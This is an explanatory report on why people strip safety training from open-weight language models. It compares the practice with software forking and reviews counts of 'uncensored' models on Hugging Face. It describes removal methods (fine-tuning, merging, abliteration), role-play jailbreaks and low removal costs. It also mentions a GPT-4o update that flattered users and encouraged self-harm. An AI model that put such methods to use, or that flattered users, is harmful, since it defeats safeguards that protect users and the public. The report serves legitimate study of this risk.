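# Why people modify open-weight AI models and remove their safety training

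## Open-weight models, their derivatives and software forks

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and alter it. Llama, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are well-known examples. Many people modify these models and publish the results. They may train a model in a new language or shrink it to run on a laptop. Some remove the training that makes a model refuse requests its developer judges harmful, and give the modified version a label such as "uncensored".

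Modifying open-weight models has an older parallel in software. Programmers have long had the right to fork an open-source project, which means copying it and developing the copy in their own direction. Researchers were studying why programmers do this before GitHub, now the dominant site for sharing code, opened in 2008.

### What a developer releases

A language model processes its input using a very large set of numbers called weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers should release advanced models, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training, which sets the weights, is expensive. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). Someone who downloads the weights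 gets the result of that spending and needs only a computer powerful enough to run the model.

People often call open-weight models "open source", which is usually inaccurate. Most developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and training code. Some licences, such as Meta's for Llama, are also more restrictive than open-source licences. Closed models, by contrast, are available only through the developer's own app or programming interface.

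Safety training comes late in a model's development. The developer first trains the model on a huge body of text, then trains it further towards the behaviour people prefer. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) describes two common techniques for this later stage. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use people's judgements to train a second model that scores answers, then use those scores to train the language model. In direct preference optimization, they adjust the language model's weights directly from the preference data, without a scoring model. With either technique, the model learns to refuse some requests or soften its answers to them.

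Safety training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge of French or chemistry, rather than adding a separate component, so anyone who has the weights can change them again. A company that hosts its own model can also add safeguards around it, such as filters that screen questions and answers. Developers can release filters with open weights too, but users can easily switch them off, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out. That leaves safety training as the only safeguard that still applies after release, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the Chinese developer Z.AI helped to write.

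Release is also irreversible. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after launch: monitor usage, limit how often people use the model, revoke access, update the safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model. The developer loses all these powers over a downloaded copy. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosted itself. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

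Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users from finding it. But copies survive on private machines and other sites, and no developer can force an update on them. Publishing a model's weights is therefore irreversible, whereas a developer can still open a closed model later. Z.AI responded to this problem by delaying the release of GLM-5.3's weights until vetted security partners had tested the model and the company had finished its safety evaluations.

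Developers cannot see how people use downloaded copies of their models, which matters for the study of motives as well as for safety. A company that hosts a model can look at what people ask of it. Nobody has such records for copies running on home computers, so researchers have to rely on what people publish, say and download.

### Kinds of derivative

A derivative is a published model made from another model's weights. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of who builds on whose models, reproduces instructions for annotators to count a model as derived if its maker took another model's weights and trained, compressed or merged them. A model that borrows only another model's design or code does not count.

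Hugging Face, the largest public site for publishing models, recognises four relations between a derivative and its base model, which Hugging Face's *Model Cards* sets out for people who upload:

- A fine-tune is a model that someone has trained further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as legal drafts or medical notes.
- An adapter is a separate file that modifies the model while the two run together. As *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains, a user can load it, swap it or remove it without touching the base model.
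- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one.
- A compressed copy, which practitioners call a quantized version, stores each weight with less numerical precision, for instance in 4 bits where the original used 16.

People make fine-tunes, adapters and merges to change how a model behaves. People who compress a model normally want to keep its behaviour and change only its format, so that it can run on a smaller machine. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages uploaders to provide compressed versions for users with limited computing power. However, compression can reduce accuracy somewhat, and Casper and colleagues include it among the interventions that can impair a model's safety.

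Some people edit a model's weights directly, without training it. Hugging Face has no separate relation for this, so an uploader who names the edited model's parent has to use one of the four existing relations.

Derivatives can have derivatives of their own. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced these family trees across Hugging Face in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One of their examples is Granite 3.1, an IBM language model with 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen of these came directly from IBM's model: five fine-tunes and thirteen compressed copies. Most of the first generation therefore just repackaged the model. Only two of the eighteen had descendants, and both were fine-tunes, so every later derivative came from a model whose maker had changed the original's behaviour. A model far down such a tree may inherit a trait, such as weakened refusals, that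 its maker never thought about.

### Removing safeguards, getting around them, and losing them by accident

Safeguard removal means changing a model's weights with the intention that it stop refusing. People do this by further training, by merging in a model that has already lost its refusals, or by abliteration, the practitioners' name for a family of methods that edit the weights directly. Makers and users call the result an uncensored model, and the label tends to be accurate. Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 modified models and found that they complied with 80.0% on average, against 19.2% for unmodified ones. (The unmodified models, in other words, already gave way to about one unsafe request in five.)

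A person who jailbreaks a model leaves its weights unchanged and words the prompt to get around a refusal, for example by framing the request as role-play. This takes some skill, and the provider of a hosted model may block the method a week later. Safeguard removal lasts, and once one person has done it, everyone who downloads the modified model benefits without having to know how it was done. People may well turn to either method for the same reason, and a novelist annoyed by a refusal could try either.

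Fine-tuning can also cause incidental safety loss, in which a model's refusals weaken without anyone intending it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which ordinary, commonly used training examples eroded a model's safety training. If a hospital fine-tuned a model on discharge letters and the model then refused fewer harmful requests, its results on a refusal test might resemble those of a deliberately uncensored model, even though the hospital never meant to change how the model handled such requests.

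Safeguard removal is defined by the maker's intention, which a test of the finished model cannot detect. Counting every derivative with weak refusals as deliberate removal would include many models whose makers never intended it, while counting only models labelled "uncensored" would miss any whose makers removed the safeguards without saying so.

### Forks in software

Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2020), in *How Has Forking Changed in the Last 20 Years?*, distinguish two practices called forking. In a hard fork, the traditional kind, developers copy a project and develop it separately, usually under a new name and often in competition with the original, which programmers call the upstream project. LibreOffice, for example, is a hard fork of the office suite OpenOffice. A social fork is a public copy on a site such as GitHub, which a programmer typically makes to write a small change and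 offer it back to the upstream project. Some people fork a project on these sites only to bookmark it.

In practice, there is no sharp line between social forks and hard forks. In studies that Zhou and colleagues review, around half of GitHub forks never send any code back, and many of the hard forks in their own research started as social forks, with no plan to split. A count of forks therefore includes people who broke away from a project, people who contribute to it and people who wanted a backup.

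Free and open-source licences give anyone the right to fork a project by copying the code, changing it and publishing the result. Developers have long treated this right as a protection, because contributors can leave and take the code with them if a project's leaders ignore them. For most of that time, they also regarded a hard fork as a last resort because it divided the people working on a project and duplicated their effort.

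A derivative of an open-weight model resembles a software fork in that someone copies another's work, changes it and publishes it without asking. They differ in at least two ways. First, some open-weight licences carry restrictions, so the right to modify and republish depends on the model. Makers of derivatives do not always seem to mind these restrictions. Laufer and colleagues found that licences drift from restrictive to permissive terms as models pass from parent to child, sometimes departing from the upstream licence. Second, GitHub gives forkers a standard way to offer changes to the original project, whereas the relations recorded on Hugging Face all run from base model to derivative, and none represents a change that the original developer has taken back. Wanting to contribute upstream, a common motive among software forkers, may therefore have no close equivalent among people who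 modify models.

### Producers, redistributors and users

Several people may handle a model after its original developer releases it, and it helps to distinguish three roles. The producer makes a version with the safeguards removed. The redistributor republishes models that others have made, usually as compressed copies for home computers. The end user downloads a model and runs it.

Tse and colleagues describe this division of labour by sorting the people who might use open weights into four tiers of skill and resources, from ordinary users who alter nothing to organisations with means comparable to the developer's. They are most concerned that a capable team can strip the safeguards once and publish the result for ordinary users to run. The tiers classify people by what they are able to do, as suits a risk assessment, and don't cover their motives.

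People in the three roles may well differ on that point. A producer might object to the developer's idea of harm, or enjoy the technical problem. A redistributor who compresses every popular new model may treat an uncensored one like the rest, to keep a collection complete or to serve an audience, and have no opinion about refusals. The end user may want a single story or answer. One person can fill all three roles, but the reasons producers give are evidence about producers, and it would be a mistake to assume they also apply to the far larger number of people who download their work.

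### Motives and enabling conditions

A programmer might publish a version of a model that no longer refuses requests, and write on its page that the original would not help her with the murder scenes in a crime novel. That is her stated motive. If she has also published twenty other uncensored models, each with a donation link, and there is no sign that she is writing a novel, an observer might conclude that she wants income or a name in the community. That is an inferred motive, drawn from her conduct, and she may never have expressed it. If the work took her one afternoon and cost a few dollars, that is an enabling condition. It helps explain how she could do it, but thousands of people who never tried could have done it just as quickly and cheaply.

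To remove a model's safeguards, a person needs both a motive and enabling conditions such as skill. Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two in passing when they remark that many users will lack "the skill or incentive" to do it. Writers on the subject easily confuse them because both help explain why people remove safeguards.

Evidence of stated motives comes from surveys, interviews, the pages where makers describe their models, and users' discussions. These are the only direct sources, but people prefer to give respectable reasons. The programmer may really be writing a novel, or she may say so because she thinks it sounds best.

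Motives can be inferred from what people publish, what they download and what they then do with it. Conduct is harder to misrepresent than a stated motive, but it usually fits more than one explanation. Sokhansanj, for example, found his models by searching Hugging Face for keywords and described them as modified with the "likely intention" of weakening or removing safety constraints. The keyword "uncensored" comes close to stating that intention, but he also searched for "roleplay", which a maker might use for an interactive fiction model without having meant to change its refusals. Download figures are also ambiguous because Hugging Face does not publish them per user. Someone who runs a model on a fresh cloud machine each morning may download it again every time, so the totals are a better measure of traffic than of how many people use a model.

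Software researchers have dealt with the same difficulty by combining methods. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 18 maintainers about their reasons and perceptions, and separately mined the records of thousands of projects to see what forks had done. Experiments can add a further check, because many stated reasons contain a factual claim. For example, if makers say that a model refuses harmless requests (over-refusal), researchers can test whether it does. A positive result makes the reason more believable, but cannot show that it motivated any particular maker.

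Evidence on the conditions that let people modify models comes from prices, tools, licences and the rules of hosting sites. Sokhansanj cites a team that removed most of a large model's safety protections for under 200 dollars. Such prices are relevant to how many uncensored models exist, and a further fall could well multiply the number of such models even if nobody's motives changed. Growth in their number is therefore weak evidence that more people want what they offer.

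## Surveys and interviews of people who fork software

Researchers have studied why people fork software by reading forkers' explanations on project websites, sending them questionnaires and interviewing them. Their results differ a good deal, partly because habits changed after GitHub made copying a project routine. But much of the difference comes from which forks the researchers chose and where they looked for the reasons.

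### Well-known forks and the six usual motives

Robles and González-Barahona (2012), in *A Comprehensive Study of Software Forks*, tried to list every significant fork in the history of free software, counting a fork as significant if the English Wikipedia mentioned it. In August 2011 they searched Wikipedia for "software fork", went through about 1,500 pages by hand and listed 235 candidates. To qualify, a project needed its own name, its own website and other infrastructure, and a separate community of developers. They excluded fifteen candidates, leaving 220 forks. One of those excluded was Wireshark, whose developers had renamed their own program, Ethereal, after a trademark problem.

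The researchers looked for an explanation on each fork's website instead of surveying the forkers. They usually looked on a page headed "About" or "History", and turned to the original project's site, Wikipedia or Google only if the fork's site had no explanation. They covered five to eight forks an hour and found a reason for nine in ten.

Later researchers have largely kept their categories. Zhou and colleagues list six motives, which the table below matches to Robles and González-Barahona's figures.

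| Motive | What leads to the fork | Example | Share of the 220 forks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Developers want features that the original's maintainers will not accept | Poppler, from xpdf | 27.3% |
| Discontinuation | The original's developers have stopped work on it | The Apache web server, from NCSA HTTPd | 20.0% |
| Governance | Contributors think the project's leaders ignore them | XEmacs, from GNU Emacs | 13.2% |
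| Legal | Developers object to a licence, or a trademark or law gets in the way | X.Org, from XFree86 | 10.9% |
| Commercial | A company wants a version that suits its own strategy | Apple's WebKit, from KHTML | 9.1% |
| Personal | Developers fall out over more than technical matters | OpenBSD, from NetBSD | 7.3% |

Another 2.3% were experiments, in which a minority of developers tried major changes, often with the original project's approval. The researchers found no reason for the remaining 10.0%.

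These percentages are less exact than they look. Robles and González-Barahona gave each fork one main reason, but they admit that they had trouble separating technical, governance and personal motives because many forks involved two or all three. These three categories cover almost half the sample. For example, the researchers classed Carrier, a fork of the messaging program Pidgin, as technical because Pidgin's maintainers had refused to let users resize the text box manually. They thought the argument went deeper than that, and such a dispute can also be about who makes the decisions.

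The 7.3% figure for personal motives may well be too low, because forkers also use a project's website to justify themselves. When programmers still regarded a hard fork as a last resort, a forker had good reason to write about a missing feature or an abandoned original project and not mention a feud.

They also recorded what happened after each fork. Both projects survived in 43.6% of cases. Only the original stopped in 29.8%, only the fork stopped in 13.8%, and both stopped in 8.7%. In 3.2%, the fork merged back into the original. Of the 65 originals that stopped while their forks survived, 44 were projects whose actual or expected end had prompted the fork. Without those, 21 originals stopped, compared with 30 forks.

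The Wikipedia test affects all these figures. A fork abandoned within a month is rarely mentioned in an encyclopaedia, so the sample probably overstates how often forks survive. It probably also overstates how common public disputes are, because they attract more attention than a programmer quietly adapting a tool for an employer.

Robles and González-Barahona also noticed that some projects, such as the database MySQL, had forked repeatedly. In their view, once a project has forked, developers need only minor reasons to fork it again. If so, an earlier fork makes later ones easier, and a cluster of forks around one project need not mean that its users are unusually dissatisfied.

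### Ordinary forks on SourceForge

In *To Fork or Not to Fork*, Nyman and Mikkonen (2011) studied more obscure projects. They searched SourceForge, a major hosting site before GitHub that held over 260,000 projects at the time, for programs whose developers had used the word "fork" in their short descriptions. The search covered late 1999 to the end of 2010, and they read each result to weed out programs that used the word in another sense. They found 566 programs whose developers called them forks, and could identify a motive for 381.

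Almost half of the 381 developers wanted to change what the program offered. Some added features or documentation, and about as many adapted the program to a particular group of users, such as dance studios, catering companies or astronomers. Just over a quarter made technical changes that users would hardly see, such as fixing bugs or making the program run on another operating system. Together with the first group, they account for 72% of the motives. Another 23% is split about evenly among revivals of abandoned projects, worries about licensing or the freedom of the code, adaptations to a language or country, and experiments.

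The Wikipedia study by Robles and González-Barahona counted new features as technical, but Nyman and Mikkonen counted them as content. By the Wikipedia study's definition, most of the 72% would be technical, compared with 27.3% of the forks on Wikipedia.

Disputes account for some of that gap. Nyman and Mikkonen expected many forks to come from disagreements between developers, but their data contained almost no references to any. In the Wikipedia sample, governance and personal disputes together made up about 20%. Disputes probably help to make a fork famous, which would explain part of the difference. Few people would mention a grievance in a two-line description of their program, and Nyman and Mikkonen accept that disagreements may have existed without appearing in the text.

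A few developers gave reasons that don't fit any of the six motives. One forked a program "for fun" and told readers where to find the original. Another wanted a study tool. Some effectively made backup copies, in case the original's owners later closed the source code. These reasons were rare, but they show that people sometimes fork a program they have no complaint about.

Nyman and Lindman (2013) later wrote that people most often fork a program to adapt it to a specific need. They took this from the SourceForge study, so it is not independent confirmation.

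### Forking on GitHub

Before GitHub, programmers who wanted to contribute to a project typically changed a private copy and sent the changes in as a file. On GitHub they usually work in a social fork, then send a pull request to ask the original project's maintainers to accept the changes.

Jiang, Lo and colleagues (2017), in *Why and how developers fork what from whom in GitHub*, collected 1,841,324 forks belonging to 236,344 developers. In early 2014 they also emailed 1,000 developers, chosen at random from those with at least 30 forks, and asked them an open question about why they forked. Among the 124 who replied, the most common reason was to submit pull requests. Other reasons were to fix bugs, add features or keep a copy. Jiang and colleagues concluded that people fork on GitHub mainly to contribute to the original project.

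That conclusion needs some qualification. An earlier paper by the team that studied hard forks, Zhou, Vasilescu and Kästner (2019), reported that 46% of the 124 forkers meant to contribute back. These forkers were also unusually active and may contribute more than most. Records of what people do with their forks suggest other uses. The same paper describes research on Marlin, 3D printer software with more than 5,800 forks on GitHub. Most of those forks were inactive, and their owners had used them to configure the software rather than to develop new features.

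Hard forks are rare among all these copies. Zhou and colleagues built a program to find them among GitHub's 47 million forks. It first picked out forks that met at least one of five criteria:

- the description contained the words "fork of";
- other people had sent the fork at least three pull requests;
- it had at least 100 changes of its own;
- its development had lasted more than a year;
- its owner had changed its name.

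The program then discarded likely mistakes, such as students' coursework and forks whose developers had sent much of their work back to the original project. It also dropped forks with fewer than three stars, which GitHub users give to projects that interest them. This left 15,306 hard forks, about one in every 3,000 forks on GitHub. The researchers checked 300 by hand and judged 14 to be probable errors.

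The researchers invited 242 maintainers of these forks and of the original projects to interviews, and 18 accepted. Three of the 18 spoke only as maintainers of an original project. The interviewees gave familiar reasons for forking: different technical goals or intended users (seven interviews), a discontinued project or unresponsive maintainers (three), and disagreements about governance (two).

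More than half the interviewees had a social fork that turned into a hard one. Some offered their changes to the maintainers and got no response. Others had their changes rejected, usually because the maintainers considered them outside the project's scope. One developer started by fixing an incompatibility with other software, added some features, and found that strangers were switching to his version. Only about 36% of the hard forks on GitHub had a new name, which is consistent with gradual separation, although one owner had kept the old name to credit the original project.

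A person may therefore have one reason for forking a project and another for maintaining the fork. For example, someone may have copied the project to contribute a small repair, then kept the copy going because the maintainers ignored the repair or because other people came to rely on the new version. A survey that asks for a single motive will get one of these reasons or a mixture of the two.

Zhou and colleagues also think some hard forks are unavoidable, however well the maintainers behave. A project that accepts every contribution becomes hard to maintain and use, but one that keeps to a narrow purpose will disappoint people who want something else.

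The researchers found that the old stigma had largely gone. Most interviewees thought first of social forks when asked about forking and spoke warmly of them, so the researchers often had to steer the conversation back to hard forks. Some interviewees worried that a hard fork might split a community or confuse users, but they mostly saw this as a hypothetical danger. Many fork owners did not think they were competing with the original project. One maintainer said he would even contribute to forks of his own project if they helped the wider community.

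This evidence comes mainly from people who had forked a project themselves. Maintainers of original projects were less willing to be interviewed, and those who resented a fork may have been the least willing. Still, if the stigma of forking has faded even partly, forkers have less need to present their decision as a last resort, so their stated reasons may be franker than those Robles and González-Barahona found on websites.

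People who fork software may sincerely want to merge their work back into the original, but that wish can be a poor guide to what they will do. Four interviewees said they would like to merge their forks back eventually, but none had done so or had concrete plans. Among hard forks with an active original, only about 16% had ever exchanged code with it in either direction. Zhou and colleagues blame the difficulty of combining diverged code and the lack of good tools for doing so.

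### Detailed reasons from 105 maintainers

In the largest survey of hard forkers, *Variant Forks* (2022), Businge, Zerouali and colleagues identified 491 pairs of projects in which both the original and the fork were active. ("Variant fork" is their term for a hard fork.) They wrote to 762 people who had helped maintain the forks and received 105 replies, each about a different fork.

The 105 respondents could choose more than one kind of motive, and they made 145 choices in total. The researchers then sorted the written explanations into more detailed reasons. The table lists the most common.

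| Kind of motive | Choices | Detailed reasons, with the number who gave each |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 84 | Bug and security fixes (19), different goals (17), new features (17), customisation (8), a feature the original no longer maintained (8), a different underlying technology (7) |
| Governance | 34 | Unresponsive maintainers (18), maintainers reluctant to accept a feature (15) |
| Other | 24 | Support for the forker's own projects (8), support for the original (7), poor code in the original (3) |
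| Legal | 3 | Closed source code (3) |

Some forks had little to do with their originals. One respondent had turned a list of websites that support two-factor authentication into a list of websites that accept the cryptocurrency Bitcoin Cash. Other respondents wanted much smaller changes. One liked the original's code but wanted to make it "pretty and my own". Another repaired a program that had stopped working when an outside service changed, then built other projects on the repaired copy. By the time the original's maintainer fixed the same problem, the respondent already depended on the fork.

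Seven people forked a project to support the original. One group kept students' unfinished work in a fork so that it wouldn't clutter the main project. Another developed new features in its fork and then offered them to the original project.

Technical motives account for 58% of the choices, but the technical and governance categories often describe the same event. A developer wants a change, which is technical, and the maintainers refuse it or never answer, which is a matter of governance. Thirty of the 34 respondents who chose governance also chose another category. One respondent explained that a maintainer had not wanted a feature that the respondent's own software needed, and the researchers reasonably classified this as technical, governance and other. The totals therefore don't show that governance was unimportant to the people who chose "technical". A responsive maintainer might have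 made some of those forks unnecessary.

The typical forker in this survey was an outsider who needed something the project did not provide, rather than a member of a team that had split. About 76% of respondents called the fork an individual decision, and the rest called it a community decision. In 72% of cases, none of the original developers helped maintain the fork in its first six months. Likewise, someone who modifies an open-weight model is rarely a member of the team that trained it.

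The survey cannot show how common each motive is among forks in general. Businge and colleagues required both projects to be active, which excluded anyone who had revived an abandoned project. Revivals were 20% of the forks on Wikipedia and roughly 6% of those on SourceForge. About 7% of the hard forks Zhou and colleagues studied began after the original became inactive. The survey also left out people whose forks had failed, and it could reach only people who published an email address. Only 14% of those contacted replied.

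Surveys and interviews also depend on memory. One respondent described a decision made five years earlier. Another complained that the original's maintainer had ignored a pull request for three years, and the researchers confirmed that the request dated from February 2018 and was still open in October 2021. But the respondent had sent it to merge new capabilities that the fork already had. The maintainer's silence explains why the two projects stayed separate, but it can't fully explain why the respondent created the fork. People who know how a fork turned out may describe their reasons for continuing it as their reasons for starting it.

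Businge and colleagues knew that respondents might give flattering answers about themselves, so they promised them anonymity. Some respondents were blunt, including one who said the original project's author clearly wasn't "a professional software engineer". But a maintainer who forked a project for prestige would probably still have mentioned bug fixes, and may have made some.

### Forks that follow a change of licence

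Licence disputes hardly come up in that survey, but they have produced some of the most prominent recent forks. Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, describes how these forks happen. Larger companies, often cloud providers, make money by selling a smaller company's popular open-source program as a service. Under pressure from investors, the smaller company adopts a licence that restricts such use. People who relied on the old terms may then fork the last version released under them.

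In one of the three cases Foster studied, the company Elastic replaced the open-source licence of its search software, Elasticsearch, with more restrictive ones in February 2021. Elastic complained that Amazon profited from the program without collaborating properly. The change prompted Amazon to release a fork called OpenSearch in April. Its motive was commercial, since it had been selling Elasticsearch to its cloud customers and wanted to keep offering them a similar service.

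HashiCorp changed the licence of its infrastructure software, Terraform, on 10 August 2023. A group of users published a manifesto asking the company to reverse the decision, then forked the program as OpenTofu 15 days after the change. By then, more than 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had signed up in support. None of OpenTofu's contributors had previously contributed to Terraform. Since they had no position in the original project to defend, they seem to have been protecting their access to software they used.

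In the year before the company behind the database Redis changed the software's licence in March 2024, 12 regular contributors from outside the company made 54% of the changes to the code. In the six months afterwards, no outsider contributed regularly. The fork, Valkey, appeared eight days after the licence change, and 18 of its first 29 regular contributors had worked on Redis. The company had promised in 2018 that Redis would always keep its old licence, so these contributors could reasonably feel that it had broken its word.

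Foster counted who contributed code and did not ask them why, so their motives have to be inferred from public announcements, conduct and timing. A fork that appears eight days after a licence change, with many of the same contributors, is very probably a response to that change. It is harder to say which of the six motives was behind it. The dispute is over a licence, which puts the fork in the legal category, but contributors also objected to one company's power to change the terms alone, which is a complaint about governance. Robles and González-Barahona had the same choice with LibreOffice, whose developers distrusted the commercial strategy of OpenOffice's new owner, and classed it under governance.

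Such forks remain rare. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to non-open-source licences since 2018, but found only five lasting forks, all following licence changes by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. Many users presumably disliked the other changes too, but dislike isn't enough to sustain a fork of a large program, which, as Foster points out, needs people and money for years.

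### Forks that remove something

Most people who forked software in these studies wanted to add or fix something. A few wanted to remove something, and their forks are the closest software equivalent of models with their safeguards removed.

Nyman and Mikkonen found a small group of developers on SourceForge who had forked programs mainly to remove parts of them. They wanted a lighter, simpler program, and one described the result as "lightweight, less bloated". Businge and colleagues also list a "stripped version" among their detailed reasons for forking, and one of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees called his fork a "light version" for a different group of users. These developers removed features that slowed the program down or got in the way, and do not seem to have objected to the features themselves.

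Other developers remove code because they object to it. One developer on SourceForge published a fork without the original's proprietary start-up code, and explained that only people worried about that code's copyright status needed the fork. Better-known examples are Ungoogled Chromium, a version of Google's Chromium browser without its ties to Google's web services, and VSCodium, a version of Microsoft's code editor without the components that report usage to Microsoft. These projects remove working parts because those parts serve the interests of the company that added them and some users don't want them on their machines, not to make the software faster.

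None of the six usual motives describes this objection well. Nyman and Mikkonen classed the lighter versions as a way to focus a program on particular users, and the version without start-up code under licensing. A researcher using the six categories could call Ungoogled Chromium a technical fork, because its makers change what the browser does, or a governance fork, because they reject a decision made upstream. No study treats removal as a separate category, so the surveys don't show how many people forked software to remove something, or how many of those did so on principle.

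## Counts of published derivatives and of models with safeguards removed

Hugging Face hosted about 1.86 million models in mid-2025, only a small fraction of them with their safeguards removed. Most people who modify a model do so for other reasons, and their changes are a useful baseline for judging how unusual safeguard removal is.

### What most derivatives change

Laufer and colleagues compared derivatives with their parents using the labels and descriptions that accompany models on the site. Only 23% of derivatives list a different task from their parent, such as classifying text instead of generating it, and only 15% have a different licence. The listed languages change more. Developers of large base models tend to list many languages, while people who fine-tune these models usually list one or a few, most often English.

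A typical derivative therefore does the same kind of job as its parent for a narrower set of users, much as some SourceForge developers adapted programs for astronomers or caterers. But the labels do not record tone, style or how often a model refuses requests. If one person trained a model to draft contracts and another removed its refusals, the two derivatives could have identical labels.

A maker's reasons are more likely to appear in the model's description, which Hugging Face calls a model card. A third of all models on the site have no card. Derivatives usually have one, but on average it is about half as long as the parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card that contains a phrase such as "automatically generated". A card filled in by software is unlikely to explain why someone made the model. Researchers can therefore learn the motives only of makers who wrote something themselves,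 and those makers may not be typical.

Google's licence for its Gemma models forbids pornographic uses, including "sexual chatbots", and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the same terms. When makers of Gemma derivatives list a different licence, they most often choose Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions. Laufer and colleagues infer that makers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Some makers may have picked a familiar licence without reading Google's, so their choice is weak evidence that they wanted to do anything Google forbids.

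### People who compress and adapt models

A count of models gives equal weight to one that nobody uses and one that millions download. *Economies of Open Intelligence* instead counts downloads, with at most one per user, per model, per day. Among models released in the year to August 2025, over 22% of downloads went to three groups that mainly convert other developers' models into formats that suit particular programs or Apple computers.

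Demand for compressed models has grown as models have become larger. Between 2023 and 2025, the average size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters to about 20 billion, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. Most downloads are still of small models, but some people want very large ones and need a compressed copy to run them. Among the most popular models, compressed ones rose from 1.1% of downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

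Other intermediaries adapt models for artistic purposes. After the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022, hobbyists published thousands of adapters and fine-tuned versions, many of them to reproduce a particular artistic style. According to Laufer and colleagues, another image generator, FLUX.1-dev, has more derivatives than any other model on Hugging Face. Models published by individuals with no listed affiliation now receive 39% of downloads, up from 17% in 2022 and earlier, while the share for companies' models has fallen from 69% to 37%.

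People mostly modify open-weight models to make them fit on their machines, work in their language or draw in a style they like, rather than to stop them refusing requests.

### Four counts of models with safeguards removed

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, collected 17,104 language models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). They then trained a classifier to identify uncensored models from their descriptions and their links to other models and datasets. For example, a model made by fine-tuning an uncensored model on toxic text is probably uncensored too. The classifier labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. The researchers examined only the 17,104 they collected, although the paper presents the 11,598 as a find among more than 700,000 models on the site. The 700,000 figure is the site's total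 for June 2024, a year before they finished collecting.

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj found 8,608 repositories using only keywords. A repository is the page that holds a model's files, and most hold one model.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a report from the AI security company 10a Labs, separates the models that producers made from the compressed copies that redistributors published. The company searched for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and also collected everything published by 15 producers already known to be prolific. It then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 results.

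The most recent figure covers only abliterated models. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 of them in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The story also cites NCITE, a counter-terrorism research consortium in Nebraska, as finding that abliterated models now outnumber those with safeguards removed by other methods.

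| Source | Date of count | Total | What the total includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | July 2025 | 11,598 models | Language models without effective safeguards, whether or not anyone removed them |
| *Uncensored AI in the Wild* | September 2025 | 8,608 repositories | Language models that matched keywords for uncensoring or role-play |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies | Models published since January 2024 whose makers removed the safeguards on purpose, in GPT-5's judgement |
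| WYSU | May 2026 | Over 6,000 models | Abliterated models only |

### Why the totals differ

Much of the difference comes from compressed copies. Lin and colleagues found 8,647 compressed versions of other uncensored models, about three-quarters of their total. The remaining 2,900 or so include 1,620 models that developers trained or fine-tuned, 744 merges and 548 abliterated models. 10a Labs found 3,471 originals and 547 merges. The two studies cover different periods and define an uncensored model differently, so these figures are close partly by luck. Still, they suggest that people had deliberately removed a model's safeguards a few thousand times by early 2026, and that the larger totals consist mostly of repackaged copies.

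Lin and colleagues call a model uncensored if it lacks proper safeguards, even if it never had any, so their list overstates how many people have removed safeguards. Seven of the ten most-downloaded models on it are original developers' own releases: three from the French company Mistral, and GPT-J and three GPT-Neo models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained GPT-J and GPT-Neo only to predict text, at a time when developers did not yet routinely give models safety training, so there was nothing to remove. Lin and colleagues note that Mistral-7B-v0.1, the most popular model on their list, has no moderation mechanisms. Their definition makes sense for a study of cybercrime, since it doesn't matter to a criminal whether a model's safeguards were removed or never existed.

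They also report a creation date of 2 March 2022 for the first 36 uncensored models. Laufer and colleagues explain that Hugging Face began recording creation dates that day and gave the same date to every older model, so the shared date is not evidence of a sudden burst of activity.

Sokhansanj's total is uncertain because his search could match models that still have their safeguards. He searched names, tags and descriptions for terms including "roleplay", "unlock", "freed" and "jailbreak". Many interactive fiction models would match "roleplay", and a model described as resistant to jailbreaks could match "jailbreak". Other studies suggest how large such errors can be. When Lin and colleagues tested keyword matching on models whose status they already knew, it sorted only 74% of them correctly. GPT-5 rejected 30% of the results from 10a Labs' search. If 30% of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories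 were also false matches, about 6,000 would be genuine, but he used different search terms, so his error rate may differ.

10a Labs used the definition closest to safeguard removal, which was whether someone had intentionally weakened the model's refusals. But it ran GPT-5 only once per repository, and nobody checked the answers. The company acknowledges that it did not measure how many uncensored models GPT-5 missed or how many ordinary ones it wrongly counted as uncensored. Lin and colleagues tested 84 of the models on their list with harmful requests and confirmed that all 84 were uncensored by their definition.

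All these counts probably miss some models, such as unlabelled ones and those on private machines or other hosting sites. Sokhansanj deliberately left out image generators, which people routinely modify to make pornography and fraudulent deepfakes, so the totals for language models do not measure how many people remove safeguards across all types of AI model.

### Their share of models and downloads

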